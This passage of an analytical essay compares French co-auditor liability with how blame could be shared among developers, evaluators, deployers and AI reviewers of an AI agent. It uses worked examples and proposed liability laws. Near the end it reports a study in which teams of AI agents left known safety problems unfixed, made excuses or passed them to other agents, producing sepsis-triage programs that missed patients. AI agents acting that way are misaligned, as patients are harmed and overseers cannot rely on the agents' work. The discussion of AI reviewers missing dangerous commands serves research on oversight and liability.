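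A lower court had held the auditors liable, but the court of appeal in Douai reversed its decision. Until after June 2006, the auditors had not received documents showing that the sale had followed the required procedure. A detailed legal opinion in October removed many of their remaining doubts, and they certified the accounts in November. The Cour de cassation agreed that their temporary refusal to certify was not a fault, even though the procedure turned out to have been correct.

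The case involved no award for a whole loss, but it affects co-auditors' incentives. A firm that finds its partner's evidence inadequate may have to delay the report, and the client may blame it for the delay. The judgment suggests that the firm is safe if it has good reasons for its doubts, even if further work resolves them. A firm can also state its disagreement in the report, so that the law no longer treats it as sharing its partner's opinion, but it remains liable for its own faults and may lose the client.

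### How often investors can use the rule

Liability for the whole loss deters careless auditors only if victims are likely to sue. HCJP reports that auditors can be liable for false information given to financial markets, but that almost all the case law concerns companies and their officers. Shareholders have had to bring individual claims, although courts can hear many of them together. France introduced a broader system of class actions in April 2025, but lawyers disagree about whether it covers investors' losses from false information.

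The loss a court recognizes may also be much smaller than the fall in the value of the shares. HCJP explains that French courts have mostly compensated investors for losing the opportunity to make a better-informed decision. Suppose an investor loses €100 after a fraud, and a court values that lost opportunity at €30. An auditor liable for the whole loss would then pay €30. Joint liability still protects the investor if the company or one of the auditors is bankrupt, but each firm has less at stake than the fall in share value would suggest.

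### How cross-review makes reliance risky

NEP 100 requires co-auditors to review each other's work, so a firm that relies blindly on its co-auditor may be at fault. Liability for the whole loss increases the cost of that fault. Without the duty to review, a firm that did its own tests carefully would often not be at fault, so it would owe nothing for its co-auditor's mistakes, even under a rule of liability for the whole loss.

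An invented example separates the two effects. Firm B has tested a company's inventories badly. A review by firm A would cost 1 and remove a 5% chance that investors lose 100, an expected loss of 5. If firm A skips the review and the loss occurs, a court assigns 60% of the fault to the company, 30% to firm B and 10% to firm A. If a party is insolvent, the solvent parties cover its share in proportion to their own fault.

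| Who can pay | Firm A's expected payment for skipping, no duty to review | Duty to review, proportionate liability | Duty to review, liability for the whole loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Both auditors, but not the company | 0 | 0.5 | 1.25 |
| Only firm A | 0 | 0.5 | 5 |

Without a duty to review, firm A always saves money by skipping the review. A duty combined with proportionate liability is not enough, because the review would cost firm A 1 and save it 0.5. If the company is bankrupt, liability for the whole loss makes the review worthwhile for firm A. If firm B is also bankrupt, skipping the review costs firm A 5, which equals the harm the review would have prevented.

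The rule gives a wealthy firm the strongest reason to review a co-auditor that may be unable to pay. It also gives the firm a reason to check the co-auditor's insurance and reputation before accepting the appointment. H3C notes that professional insurance covers the risk of paying for a co-auditor, which may weaken both incentives.

Cross-review could also make firm B less careful, because it might expect firm A to catch its mistakes. This risk is limited if courts assign most of the fault to the firm that did the bad tests. It would be greater if they divided the loss equally because both firms had signed the same opinion.

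### What counts as a review

Disciplinary decisions have made it harder for firms to claim they did a review when they only signed a form. In February 2026, H2A's *Décision de la Commission des sanctions N° FR 2023-20 S* (2026) dealt with co-auditors whose file contained no record of a cross-review on the date they signed their report. H2A's digest of disciplinary rulings explains that the commission treated the review as not having happened. The auditors also had to complete the review before submitting their report, and the file had to show when they did the review.

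This rule may punish a firm that reviewed its co-auditor's work carefully but kept poor records. But without it, a firm could wait until a company collapsed and then claim it had discussed everything with its co-auditor. A record made before the report also shows what the firm knew when it signed.

Record-keeping can become a substitute for checking. H2A's commission addressed this problem in another case in July 2025. It accepted that co-auditors do not have to repeat each other's tests, but found the auditors' questionnaires and worksheets inadequate because they did not show that the auditors had analyzed the evidence critically, or even what their partners had tested and how extensively.

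The commission has also rejected the excuse that a co-auditor refused to share its files. Co-auditors must give each other unrestricted access, and professional secrecy does not apply between them. A firm that cannot see its co-auditor's evidence must therefore resolve the problem before it signs.

Auditors of group accounts have a further temptation to rely on others, because each subsidiary has often already been audited. In H2A's *Décision FR 2023-50, la société Syrec et M. Chamouleau* (2025), the commission held that an auditor could not rely solely on those audits and the co-auditor's work, but also had to do its own work on the consolidated accounts. Consolidation can introduce errors that do not appear in any single company's accounts, such as counting a sale between two subsidiaries as income for the group.

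A much larger case involved Agripole, the French food group that owned the William Saurin brand. After its founder died in November 2016, managers told the auditors about frauds of nearly €240 million affecting customer accounts and advances to suppliers. The auditors had approved the accounts of the group's companies without reservation for several years.

H3C's *Rapporteur général contre MM. Gravier, Krief, Sardet, Schwaller et Tamet* sets out the disciplinary charges. They accused Mazars, one of France's largest audit firms, of issuing 41 opinions without adequate support. They also accused it of breaching NEP 100 in its audits of Agripole and two subsidiaries from 2012 to 2015, citing the standard's requirements to balance the work, examine the accounts together and document the audit.

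Mazars shared the Agripole audit with a much smaller firm, Michel Tamet & associés, until 2014. At the two subsidiaries, its co-auditors were firms in the PwC network. The charges therefore covered some audits by two large firms and some by a large firm and a small one. Economic theory suggests these pairings can create quite different incentives.

### Why the choice of partner matters

In *Do Joint Audits Improve or Impair Audit Quality?*, Deng, Lu, Simunic and Ye (2014) compared audits by one big firm with joint audits by two big firms or by a big firm and a small one. They measured audit quality by the precision of the evidence, meaning how reliably it shows whether the accounts are right. Joint auditors divide the cost of any misstatement they miss, and each chooses how much evidence to gather.

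Two big firms together produce evidence as precise as one big firm would alone, but a big firm paired with a small one may produce less precise evidence. To see why in a simplified version of the model, suppose each unit of precision reduces the expected cost of misstatements by 12. A big firm's cost for each additional unit rises steadily, from almost nothing for the first to 6 for the sixth and 12 for the twelfth. A small firm pays twice as much for each unit because it has less expertise.

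A big firm working alone bears the full cost of misstatements, so it stops at 12 units of precision. If it bears only half of that cost, an additional unit saves it 6, so it stops at 6. In general, a big firm's precision is 12 times its share of the misstatement cost, and a small firm's is half as much for the same share.

| Auditors | Share of misstatement cost | Units from each firm | Total precision |
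|---|---|---|---|
| One big firm | 100% | 12 | 12 |
| Two big firms | 50% and 50% | 6 and 6 | 12 |
| Two big firms | 70% and 30% | 8.4 and 3.6 | 12 |
| Big firm and small firm | 50% and 50% | 6 and 3 | 9 |
| Big firm and small firm | 80% and 20% | 9.6 and 1.2 | 10.8 |

When both firms are big, free-riding cancels out the whole advantage of having a second firm. Dividing the work makes additional evidence cheaper, because each firm can stop before its costs become high. But because the firms share the cost of misstatements, each has less reason to gather that evidence. If each bore the full cost of misstatements, each would produce 12 units of evidence, for a total of 24.

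Two big firms produce exactly as much precision as one only if the cost of each additional unit of evidence rises at a constant rate, whether high or low. They would produce less if the rise slowed as a firm gathered more evidence, and more if it accelerated.

Bringing in a small firm reduces precision because part of the incentive goes to a firm that gathers evidence less efficiently. The big firm does less because its share is smaller, and the small firm's work does not fully make up for it. Giving the big firm a larger share reduces the problem. This result does not mean that small firms are careless, and a small firm that could gather the same evidence as efficiently as a big one would cause no loss of precision in this version.

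### Do the model's cost shares fit French law?

The model's fixed shares are closest to French law when both auditors can pay and a court treats them as equally at fault. H3C's view that co-auditors normally hold the same opinion makes a finding of equal fault possible. If a court looks only at the joint report, it may divide the loss equally even if one firm worked much harder.

The model fits less well if the court examines each firm's file. A firm that did its tests and cross-review properly owes nothing, while a careless co-auditor may owe the whole loss. As in the earlier examples of negligence, this can make care worthwhile for both firms. The records that NEP 100 requires therefore affect incentives, because they show whether each firm did its work and so help a court avoid charging a careful firm for a careless one's failure.

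Fixed shares also leave out the possibility that one firm cannot pay its share. Suppose a misstatement costs 100, a court divides it equally between a big firm and a small one, and the small firm can pay only 20. Under proportionate liability, the big firm pays 50 and produces 6 units of precision, while the small firm produces 1.2, for a total of 7.2. Under *in solidum* liability, the big firm pays 80 and total precision rises to 10.8. French law should therefore reduce the problem that Deng and colleagues identified, although precision in this example is still below the 12 units that one big firm would produce alone.

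The requirement to balance the work may have the opposite effect. If hours have to stay close to 60/40, a big firm cannot take on much more of the audit even when it is the more efficient of the two. But the requirement also stops the small firm from doing almost nothing, and it helps the small firm learn enough about the company to review its partner's work. The simplified model leaves out this benefit because it adds up the two firms' evidence and assumes that neither firm corrects the other's mistakes.

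Disciplinary penalties also give each firm an incentive that adding a second firm does not weaken. H3C explains that regulators assess each co-auditor's fault separately and that sanctions are personal, so one firm's penalty does not reduce the other's. Suppose each auditor responsible for a misstatement faced a penalty equal to 20% of the misstatement's cost, in addition to damages. A big firm working alone would bear 120% of the cost and produce 14.4 units of precision. Two big firms would each bear 70% and produce 16.8 units in total.

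Sanctions can also apply when nobody has suffered a loss. During routine checks of audit files, H3C's inspectors examined whether co-auditors had properly cross-reviewed each other's work. A firm that skips the review therefore risks a penalty even if its co-auditor's work was sound.

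## Sharing blame among reviewers of AI systems

French co-auditors belong to one profession, examine the same accounts and sign the same report. The reviewers of an AI system have much less in common. They check different things at different times, some of them work for the company they are checking, and one may be software that nobody can sue.

Suppose a gas utility uses an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks instead of only answering questions, to adjust the pressure in its pipes. The agent runs on a model built by another company. Five checks stand between the agent and an accident:

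- The developer tests the model before releasing it.
- An outside evaluator examines the model for dangerous behavior, usually under an agreement with the developer.
- The utility, as the deployer (the organization that puts the system to use), tries the agent on a simulation of its network.
- A second AI system, the AI reviewer, screens every command before it takes effect.
- A human engineer approves the commands that the AI reviewer marks as risky.

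The agent orders a pressure increase that is safe in most districts but dangerous in one with old pipes. The AI reviewer classifies the command as routine, so the engineer never sees it. Fires destroy homes worth $100 million. The developer never tested the model on old pipes, the evaluator tested it without connecting it to a network, and the utility simulated only its newer districts.

### Who can be sued, and who can pay

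In the United States, ordinary negligence law covers most of these parties. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan (2026) expects judge-made tort law to be the main legal control on the most advanced AI until legislatures regulate it. Courts have not settled whether AI models count as products. If they do, victims may be able to recover without proving carelessness. In an early ruling in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal court in Florida treated chatbots as products.

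The developer is the most obvious defendant. Several lawsuits over suicides and killings allege that OpenAI cut safety testing short before it released GPT-4o. OpenAI replied in one of them that it had tested the model thoroughly. Another complaint, by First County Bank, also alleges that a reviewer, Microsoft, approved the release through a joint safety board while knowing that the testing had been cut short. If courts accept that argument, a company could owe damages for approving another company's model.

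The homeowners could also sue the utility, which is liable for mistakes its engineer makes at work. The evaluator is harder to sue because it has no contract with them. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), New York's highest court held that a lender could not sue an auditor for mere negligence without being the auditor's client. Courts are usually more willing to recognize a duty when people suffer physical harm, so the homeowners would have a better chance than the lender did.

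Even if plaintiffs won, the evaluator might have little money to pay them. METR, one of the best-known evaluators, is a nonprofit. Ramakrishnan points out that such organizations rely on developers to give them access voluntarily, and that many of their staff used to work for developers and may still own shares in them. Auditors have a similar conflict of interest because they depend on their clients' fees.

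The AI reviewer has no assets, so the homeowners can recover for its mistake only from the utility that runs it or the company that built it.

### Four approaches to liability

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and makes manufacturers liable for defects however careful they were. Makers of defective components, importers and certain other businesses can also be liable. When several of these parties are liable for the same damage, they are jointly and severally liable.

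The directive's list of economic operators does not include outside evaluators or businesses that only use a product, although a business that substantially modifies a product can count as its manufacturer. The homeowners would therefore have to sue the evaluator, and probably the utility, under national negligence law. The company that built the AI reviewer could be liable under the directive if its software was a defective component of the system.

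The directive also allows a manufacturer that uses a small software company's component to agree not to seek contribution from that company. Victims can still sue the small company, but it does not have to reimburse a much larger business.

The *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, a model bill that the advocacy group Future of Life Institute wrote for US states, would apply joint and several liability when a defective AI model causes harm. It would cover every developer, distributor and deployer whose conduct was a proximate cause of the harm. Courts would divide the damages among them by considering how much each contributed to the harm and the defect, what information each had about the model's risks, and how close each one's actions were to the harm.

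The institute argues that developers control the information needed to judge a model's safety, and that they use contracts to shift liability to customers who can do little testing of their own. Its bill would void any clause requiring another company in the chain to cover the developer's liability. Without this provision, a powerful developer could make other companies agree, before any accident, to pay whatever share of the damages a court later assigned to the developer.

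The model bill does not name outside evaluators. Its definition of the chain covers those who design, train, modify, release, distribute, integrate or deploy a model, and an evaluator that only tests one does none of these things. Independent testing still matters, because a court must consider the scope, rigor and independence of the developer's tests when deciding whether the model was defective.

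The bill also limits how much a human approver can protect the developer. A court can still find the model defective if a control exists on paper but is impractical to use in realistic conditions. Approval by an engineer who sees only the commands an AI reviewer selects might be such a control.

The *AI LEAD Act*, a U.S. Senate bill by Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would put most of the liability on developers. A deployer would ordinarily be liable only if it substantially modifies a system or intentionally misuses it. But if the developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach, the deployer can be liable to the same extent as the developer would have been. This gives deployers a reason to avoid developers that might go bankrupt.

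The bill's rule for cases where both parties are at fault is confusing. Each may be "jointly and severally liable for the portion of harm caused by that person's conduct". If a court treats a 60% share of the blame as 60% of the harm, the rule amounts to proportionate liability. But if the fires would not have happened without both parties' failures, each party caused the whole loss.

The bill might also cover outside evaluators by accident. It counts anyone who "designs" an AI system as a developer, and it defines design to include testing and auditing, so a plaintiff could argue that an independent auditor is a developer. The drafters more likely had the developer's own audits in mind, but an evaluator could not be sure that a court would agree.

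| | Who is liable | If the developer is bankrupt | Outside evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU directive | Manufacturers, component makers and certain other businesses | Any other liable operators owe the whole loss | Not listed |
| Future of Life Institute's model bill | Developers, distributors and deployers | Any other liable parties owe the whole loss | Not named |
| AI LEAD Act | Developers, and deployers in some cases | The deployer can take the developer's place | Unclear |

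A fourth approach is to reward developers that submit to outside review. California's SB 813, a 2025 bill, proposed that the state license private organizations to certify AI models and certified developers get extra protection in lawsuits over injuries and property damage. This would encourage developers to hire reviewers and would make the cost of liability easier to predict.

Certification could also leave victims with nobody to sue. US law on public offerings lets an underwriter rely on audited accounts partly because the auditor is liable for its own work. If a certificate protects the developer and the certifier owes victims nothing, neither has much reason to make sure the certificate is right. Protecting certified developers therefore makes more sense if careless certifiers are liable.

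### Why liability can discourage testing

Ramakrishnan broadly supports negligence liability for AI developers but warns that it can discourage them from investigating risks. A developer that tests its model creates records that victims can use to prove that the model was dangerous and that the developer knew it. That knowledge can also expose the developer to punitive damages, which courts add to compensation to punish. The developer can cite its tests as evidence of care, but this benefit may not outweigh the legal risk.

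A developer can save money by not investigating a suspected flaw. Suppose the flaw would create a 10% chance of a $100 million loss, which is an expected harm of $10 million. An evaluator could confirm the flaw for $1 million, and fixing it would cost another $6 million. If nobody investigates, victims have only a 50% chance of proving that the developer was careless, so its expected liability is $5 million. The developer therefore saves $2 million by not investigating, even though spending $7 million on testing and fixing the model would prevent $10 million in expected harm.

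Strict liability would solve the problem in this example, because the developer would expect to pay the full $10 million whether or not it investigated. Ramakrishnan doubts that it would solve the problem in general, because evidence of culpability would still increase awards and victims would still have to prove that the model caused their loss. His example is a developer deciding whether to publish its model for anyone to download. After a cyberattack, victims may struggle to show that the attacker used a downloaded model, whereas a developer that provides access through its own servers can keep logs that could serve as evidence. Strict liability could therefore encourage developers to publish their models for download, even though that is riskier.

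One of his suggestions is to impose extra damages on a developer that harms someone after failing to hire competent, independent evaluators. In the example, doubling damages would raise the cost of not looking for the flaw to $10 million, more than the $7 million needed to find and fix it, so the developer would investigate. But if other companies paid 40% of the loss, doubling would raise the developer's cost of not looking only from $3 million to $6 million, which is still less than $7 million. The penalty therefore has to be larger when the developer expects others to share the damages.

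The Future of Life Institute's model bill addresses part of the problem by requiring developers to keep safety records for six years. If records are missing, a court may assume that they would have hurt the developer's case. The court also considers the quality of testing when deciding whether a model is defective, so a developer cannot safely skip testing altogether. But the developer would still have reason to choose tests that are unlikely to reveal expensive problems.

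Ramakrishnan's objection applies to liability in general and favors neither joint and several nor proportionate liability. It is a stronger argument against basing the split on what each party knew, as the 1995 US Act does. Applying that rule to AI developers would increase the reward for ignorance in a field where many risks are still poorly understood. He concludes that liability must be combined with rules that require developers to investigate before anyone is hurt.

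### Dividing a $100 million loss

Suppose a court finds the developer 60% responsible for the fires, the utility 20%, the evaluator 10% and the AI reviewer 10%. Research on how defendants respond to each liability rule covers auditors and others but not yet AI evaluators, so predictions about these four parties are inferences from that research.

Courts normally assign fault to people and organizations, but defendants could try to blame the AI reviewer, just as the Enron defendants wanted to blame people whom investors could not sue. If they succeeded under proportionate liability, the plaintiff could not collect the reviewer's 10% share unless its operator were liable for it.

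| Final burden ($ million) | All can pay, proportionate, nobody answers for the AI reviewer | All can pay, either rule, utility answers for it | Developer bankrupt, proportionate, utility answers for it | Developer bankrupt, joint and several, missing share spread by fault | Developer bankrupt, joint and several, homeowners pursue evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 60 | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
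| Utility | 20 | 30 | 30 | 75 | 30 |
| Evaluator | 10 | 10 | 10 | 25 | 70 |
| Homeowners | 10 | 0 | 60 | 0 | 0 |

Under a cap like the one in the 1995 US Act, the developer's bankruptcy would raise the utility's payment from $30 million to $45 million and the evaluator's from $10 million to $15 million. The homeowners would lose the remaining $40 million.

Letting courts assign blame to software would also distort how companies organize their checks. If a human employee had screened the agent's commands and made the same mistake, the utility would owe that employee's 10% as well as its own 20%. Replacing the employee with software would save the utility $10 million after an accident, even if the software was no better at the job. The utility might choose worse software, because the more blame a court put on the software, the less the utility would pay.

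The simplest solution is to treat the AI reviewer as part of its operator's own operations. The model bill moves toward this by denying AI models legal personhood and ruling out the defense that a model acted autonomously or unexpectedly. If the utility bought a badly designed reviewer, it could seek contribution from the company that built it. The model bill does not clearly cover that company, however, because it applies to the chain behind the model that "caused harm", and the reviewer only failed to prevent the harm.

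### A small evaluator and a very large loss

In the last column of the table, the evaluator has 10% of the responsibility but bears 70% of the loss. But if it has assets of $5 million and no insurance, it goes bankrupt whether it owes $10 million or $70 million. Joint and several liability then gives it no more reason to be careful than proportionate liability would, and the homeowners collect no more from it.

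Requiring insurance would change this but could drive the evaluator out of the market. Suppose that even when it works carefully, 1% of its assignments end with a court mistakenly ordering it to contribute to a loss like this one. Insurance would cost about $100,000 per assignment to cover the $10 million it would owe under proportionate liability, and about $700,000 to cover the $70 million it would owe under joint and several liability. If the evaluator earns $400,000 per assignment before paying for insurance, it can stay in business only under proportionate liability.

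If a reviewer's work was worth more than it cost, society would lose if that reviewer stopped reviewing AI systems. For example, an evaluation that reduced the chance of a $100 million loss from 3% to 2% would prevent $1 million in expected harm.

Evaluators could raise their fees instead of leaving, as Laux and Newman argued about auditors. A developer might pay another $300,000 or more if the law or its customers required an evaluation, but a developer that can do without one may refuse. The risk of driving evaluators away is therefore greatest when outside evaluation is voluntary.

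Legislators could cap a small evaluator's liability at the amount it can insure at a reasonable price. They could also adapt the EU rule for small software companies and let developers agree not to seek contribution from evaluators. Exempting evaluators altogether would be harder to justify, because the only penalty for a careless evaluation would be damage to their reputation, and they depend on the companies whose products they judge.

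The choice of sharing rule matters least for the worst disasters. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer with $5 billion in assets and a possible loss of $200 billion. Without precautions, the chance of this loss is 2%. The developer can choose among three sets of precautions.

| Precautions | Cost ($ million) | Chance of disaster | Expected harm ($ million) | Developer's expected loss under strict liability ($ million) |
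|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2% | 4,000 | 100 |
| Basic | 10 | 1% | 2,000 | 50 |
| Advanced | 50 | 0.5% | 1,000 | 25 |
| Comprehensive | 200 | 0.1% | 200 | 5 |

The comprehensive precautions are best for society, with a total cost of $400 million including expected harm. But under strict liability, a developer that cares only about money would choose the basic precautions, which would cost it $60 million including its expected losses. On the same measure, the advanced precautions would cost it $75 million and the comprehensive ones $205 million.

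Ramakrishnan argues that a negligence rule creates a stronger incentive, since better precautions improve the developer's chance of avoiding liability. With these numbers, that is true up to a point. If a court required the advanced precautions, the developer would adopt them, because spending $50 million to avoid liability is cheaper than the $60 million total cost of the basic ones. But if the court required the comprehensive precautions, the developer would not spend $200 million to avoid a total cost of $60 million.

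Switching between joint and several and proportionate liability would not help. A 60% share of the $200 billion loss is $120 billion, which would bankrupt the developer just as the full amount would. Even a 10% share would be $20 billion, far more than a small evaluator could pay. Only rules that apply before a disaster can make the developer take the comprehensive precautions.

### Tracing a failure to its source

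A court could assign the percentages in these examples only if it could work out who caused what. AI systems often keep detailed logs, which should make this easier than reconstructing an audit. But a log may contain hundreds of steps, and an early mistake can look harmless until much later.

Researchers call the search for the step responsible for a failure "failure attribution". *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a dataset of records of failed tasks by teams of AI agents. The aim is to find the decisive error, the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned failure into success. This resembles the but-for test of causation in law. The best method identified the responsible agent 53.5% of the time but the exact step only 14.2% of the time.

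Results have improved considerably since then. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that maps how each step used information from earlier ones, then traces suspicious steps back to their sources and forward to their effects. In one case, a team of agents had to count the films that appeared in two rankings. One agent retrieved the correct table, a second overlooked a film in it, and the team later gave the wrong total. The method correctly identified the second agent as responsible. On the 184 failures in Who&When, it identified the responsible agent up to 72.3% of the time and the exact step up to 52.7% of the time.

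Scores are higher on *Who&When Pro*, a newer collection of 12,326 failures. To build it, researchers replayed successful runs partway, then inserted an error, so they knew what caused each failure. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained a system to recognize decisive errors from a language model's internal signals.

| Exact step identified | Original Who&When | *Who&When Pro* |
|---|---|---|
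| Best method in 2025 | 14.2% | Not tested |
| DeFA | 52.7% | 80.3% |
| ReCast | 45.4% for automatically designed teams, 33.3% for hand-designed teams | 91.4% |

The methods used different samples and models, so small differences between their scores mean little. The gap between scores on the two datasets matters more. ReCast had trained on other examples from *Who&When Pro*, which helps explain its high score there. Inserted errors may also be easier to recognize than natural ones. Real accidents involve natural errors, so the lower scores are probably a better guide to what a court could expect.

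Even the answers in such datasets can be doubtful. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Kim et al., 2026) had three experts mark every step that contributed to each of 289 failures. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, all three marked only 16.2%, and just one marked 56.1%. The experts often disagreed because they had different ideas of how the agents should have approached the task. Clear rules about what each reviewer must check would reduce this kind of disagreement. The French standard for joint audits sets such rules by telling each firm what its review must cover.

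Rerunning an AI system gives courts evidence they cannot get from human gatekeepers. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) restarted AI coding agents from different points in failed runs to measure how the chance of success changed. If that chance fell from 60% to 20% after one step and to zero after another, the first step would account for two-thirds of the loss and the second for one-third. Juries make a similar apportionment by judgment.

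The restarts often contradicted other AI models that had read the same records and named the first mistake. At 66% of the steps that four leading models blamed, the agent's chance of success had not fallen. Some models also found mistakes in most of the successful runs. A human expert did little better, since the chance of success had not fallen at 5 of the 10 blamed steps that the researchers tested. An untested explanation of an accident is therefore weak evidence, even when the person or AI system giving it is confident.

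Such tests have limits. The researchers could exactly reproduce only about three-quarters of the runs they tried, and each failure took an average of 331 restarts. They studied agents working alone on software, where an automatic test shows whether the work succeeded. Recreating a gas network, a busy engineer and an older version of a model would be much harder.

Layered review also makes blame harder to assign because several parties usually fail at once. The agent gave the dangerous command, but each reviewer also missed a chance to stop it. A search for one decisive error would tend to find the agent's command and overlook the reviewers. *POIROT* (2026) introduces tests that allow for several simultaneous faults in a clinical rehabilitation system and a trading system, and counts an answer as correct only if it identifies the exact combination. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) reruns individual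 steps and uses the Shapley value to divide responsibility when those steps interact, as Lando and Schweizer proposed for careless defendants. Its validation used artificial examples with known answers.

Errors in apportionment do more harm under proportionate liability than under joint and several liability. Suppose the correct shares of a $100 million loss are 60% for a bankrupt developer, 30% for the utility and 10% for the evaluator, but the court assigns 80%, 15% and 5%. Under proportionate liability, the error cuts the homeowners' recovery from $40 million to $20 million. Under joint and several liability, they recover the full $100 million with either set of shares if the utility and the evaluator can pay.

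Joint and several liability makes it more important to decide correctly whether each party was careless at all. If the homeowners sue a careful evaluator and the court wrongly finds it 10% responsible, it pays $70 million instead of the $10 million it would pay under proportionate liability. Research on tracing errors does little to prevent that mistake, because a careful reviewer can still miss a problem. Records of what the evaluator tested and what it told the developer would help more.

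### Diffusion of responsibility among AI agents

AI agents that review each other's work can also leave problems for others to solve, although they save no money by doing so. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams running on the same Claude models. In one task, the agents had to build a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient below $1,000. No program could do both on the test data, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

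In each team, a manager divided the work among eight programmers. The teams' programs usually caught fewer cases than those built by single agents. The difference was 59 percentage points for Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, and about 35 points for two others, but only 1 and 5 points for the remaining two. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, 3 points. A model's behavior alone is therefore a poor guide to how a team of its copies will behave.

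Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program and so less likely to discover that it would miss patients. When they did discover the problem, they were less likely to fix it and more often ignored it, made excuses or left it to another agent. A statistical analysis attributed 84% of the safety gap on the sepsis task to these differences. The evidence was weaker for the news task, where the same differences consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

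The sepsis result also shows the danger of auditing components separately. Each programmer could complete its part as instructed while nobody checked whether the whole program was safe. The evaluator in the gas example made a similar mistake by testing the model without the network the agent would control.

Adding reviewers did not reliably help. Srinivasan and colleagues tried assigning separate reviewers to each programmer, having programmers review each other, and having a manager review everything. They also repeated these arrangements with instructions to consider the whole system's safety. On the sepsis task, even telling every programmer that it was personally responsible for the system's safety did not close the gap.

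Naming one programmer as safety lead worked better. The lead was responsible for the safety of the finished program and could change any part of it. On the sepsis task, having a lead raised the share of cases caught by about 26 percentage points compared with an ordinary team. Having the manager write a safety specification raised it by about 15 points, apparently by making the agents more cautious. Doing both raised it by about 32 points and was the most reliable solution.

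This supports giving one participant both the duty and the power to check the whole system, but it does not show that a single company should bear all the damages. Unlike the free-riding auditor in the earlier examples, the AI agents mostly kept to their assigned tasks, so changing the assignment could change their behavior without the threat of liability. The experiments covered only Claude models, and other models may respond differently.

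The gas utility could similarly put one engineer or team in charge of testing the connected system, with the authority to stop its release. Liability would still matter, because the utility decides whether to pay for that work.

### Correcting a model instead of paying damages

After an accident, the developer may retrain the model, or the utility may change the AI reviewer's instructions. These corrections raise some of the same questions about blame as a lawsuit, but they don't compensate the victim, so the results can be quite different.

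A court that divides a loss must make the shares add up to 100%, even when the evidence is poor, whereas an engineer can leave the cause undecided. *CARE* (2026), a system for improving customer-service agents, treats the model as only one possible source of a failure, along with its instructions, its tools and the software that judged its answer. Where possible, it replays the failure, changing the model, its instructions and its tools separately. If it cannot isolate the cause, it records that there were several causes or that the cause is unknown. Retraining a model to compensate for a broken tool could hide the real problem.

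Corrections also do not have to add up to a fixed total, so they avoid the problem Holmstrom identified in teams. If both the agent and the AI reviewer could have prevented the fires, the engineers can correct each as strongly as if it were the only cause. Miceli and Segerson try to do the same with money through a rule that charges each party for all the harm it added.

A developer's bankruptcy does not prevent a correction either, if someone still has the model and can change it. But the homeowners get nothing from an improved model.

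Wrong attributions still matter. When Shen and colleagues restarted failed runs at the point they had identified through measurement, the expected success rate rose from 44% to 57%. Restarting at the steps AI judges had blamed did not improve it. Correcting an AI reviewer for problems it could not have detected might also make it flag too many harmless commands, until the engineer began to approve flagged commands without looking.
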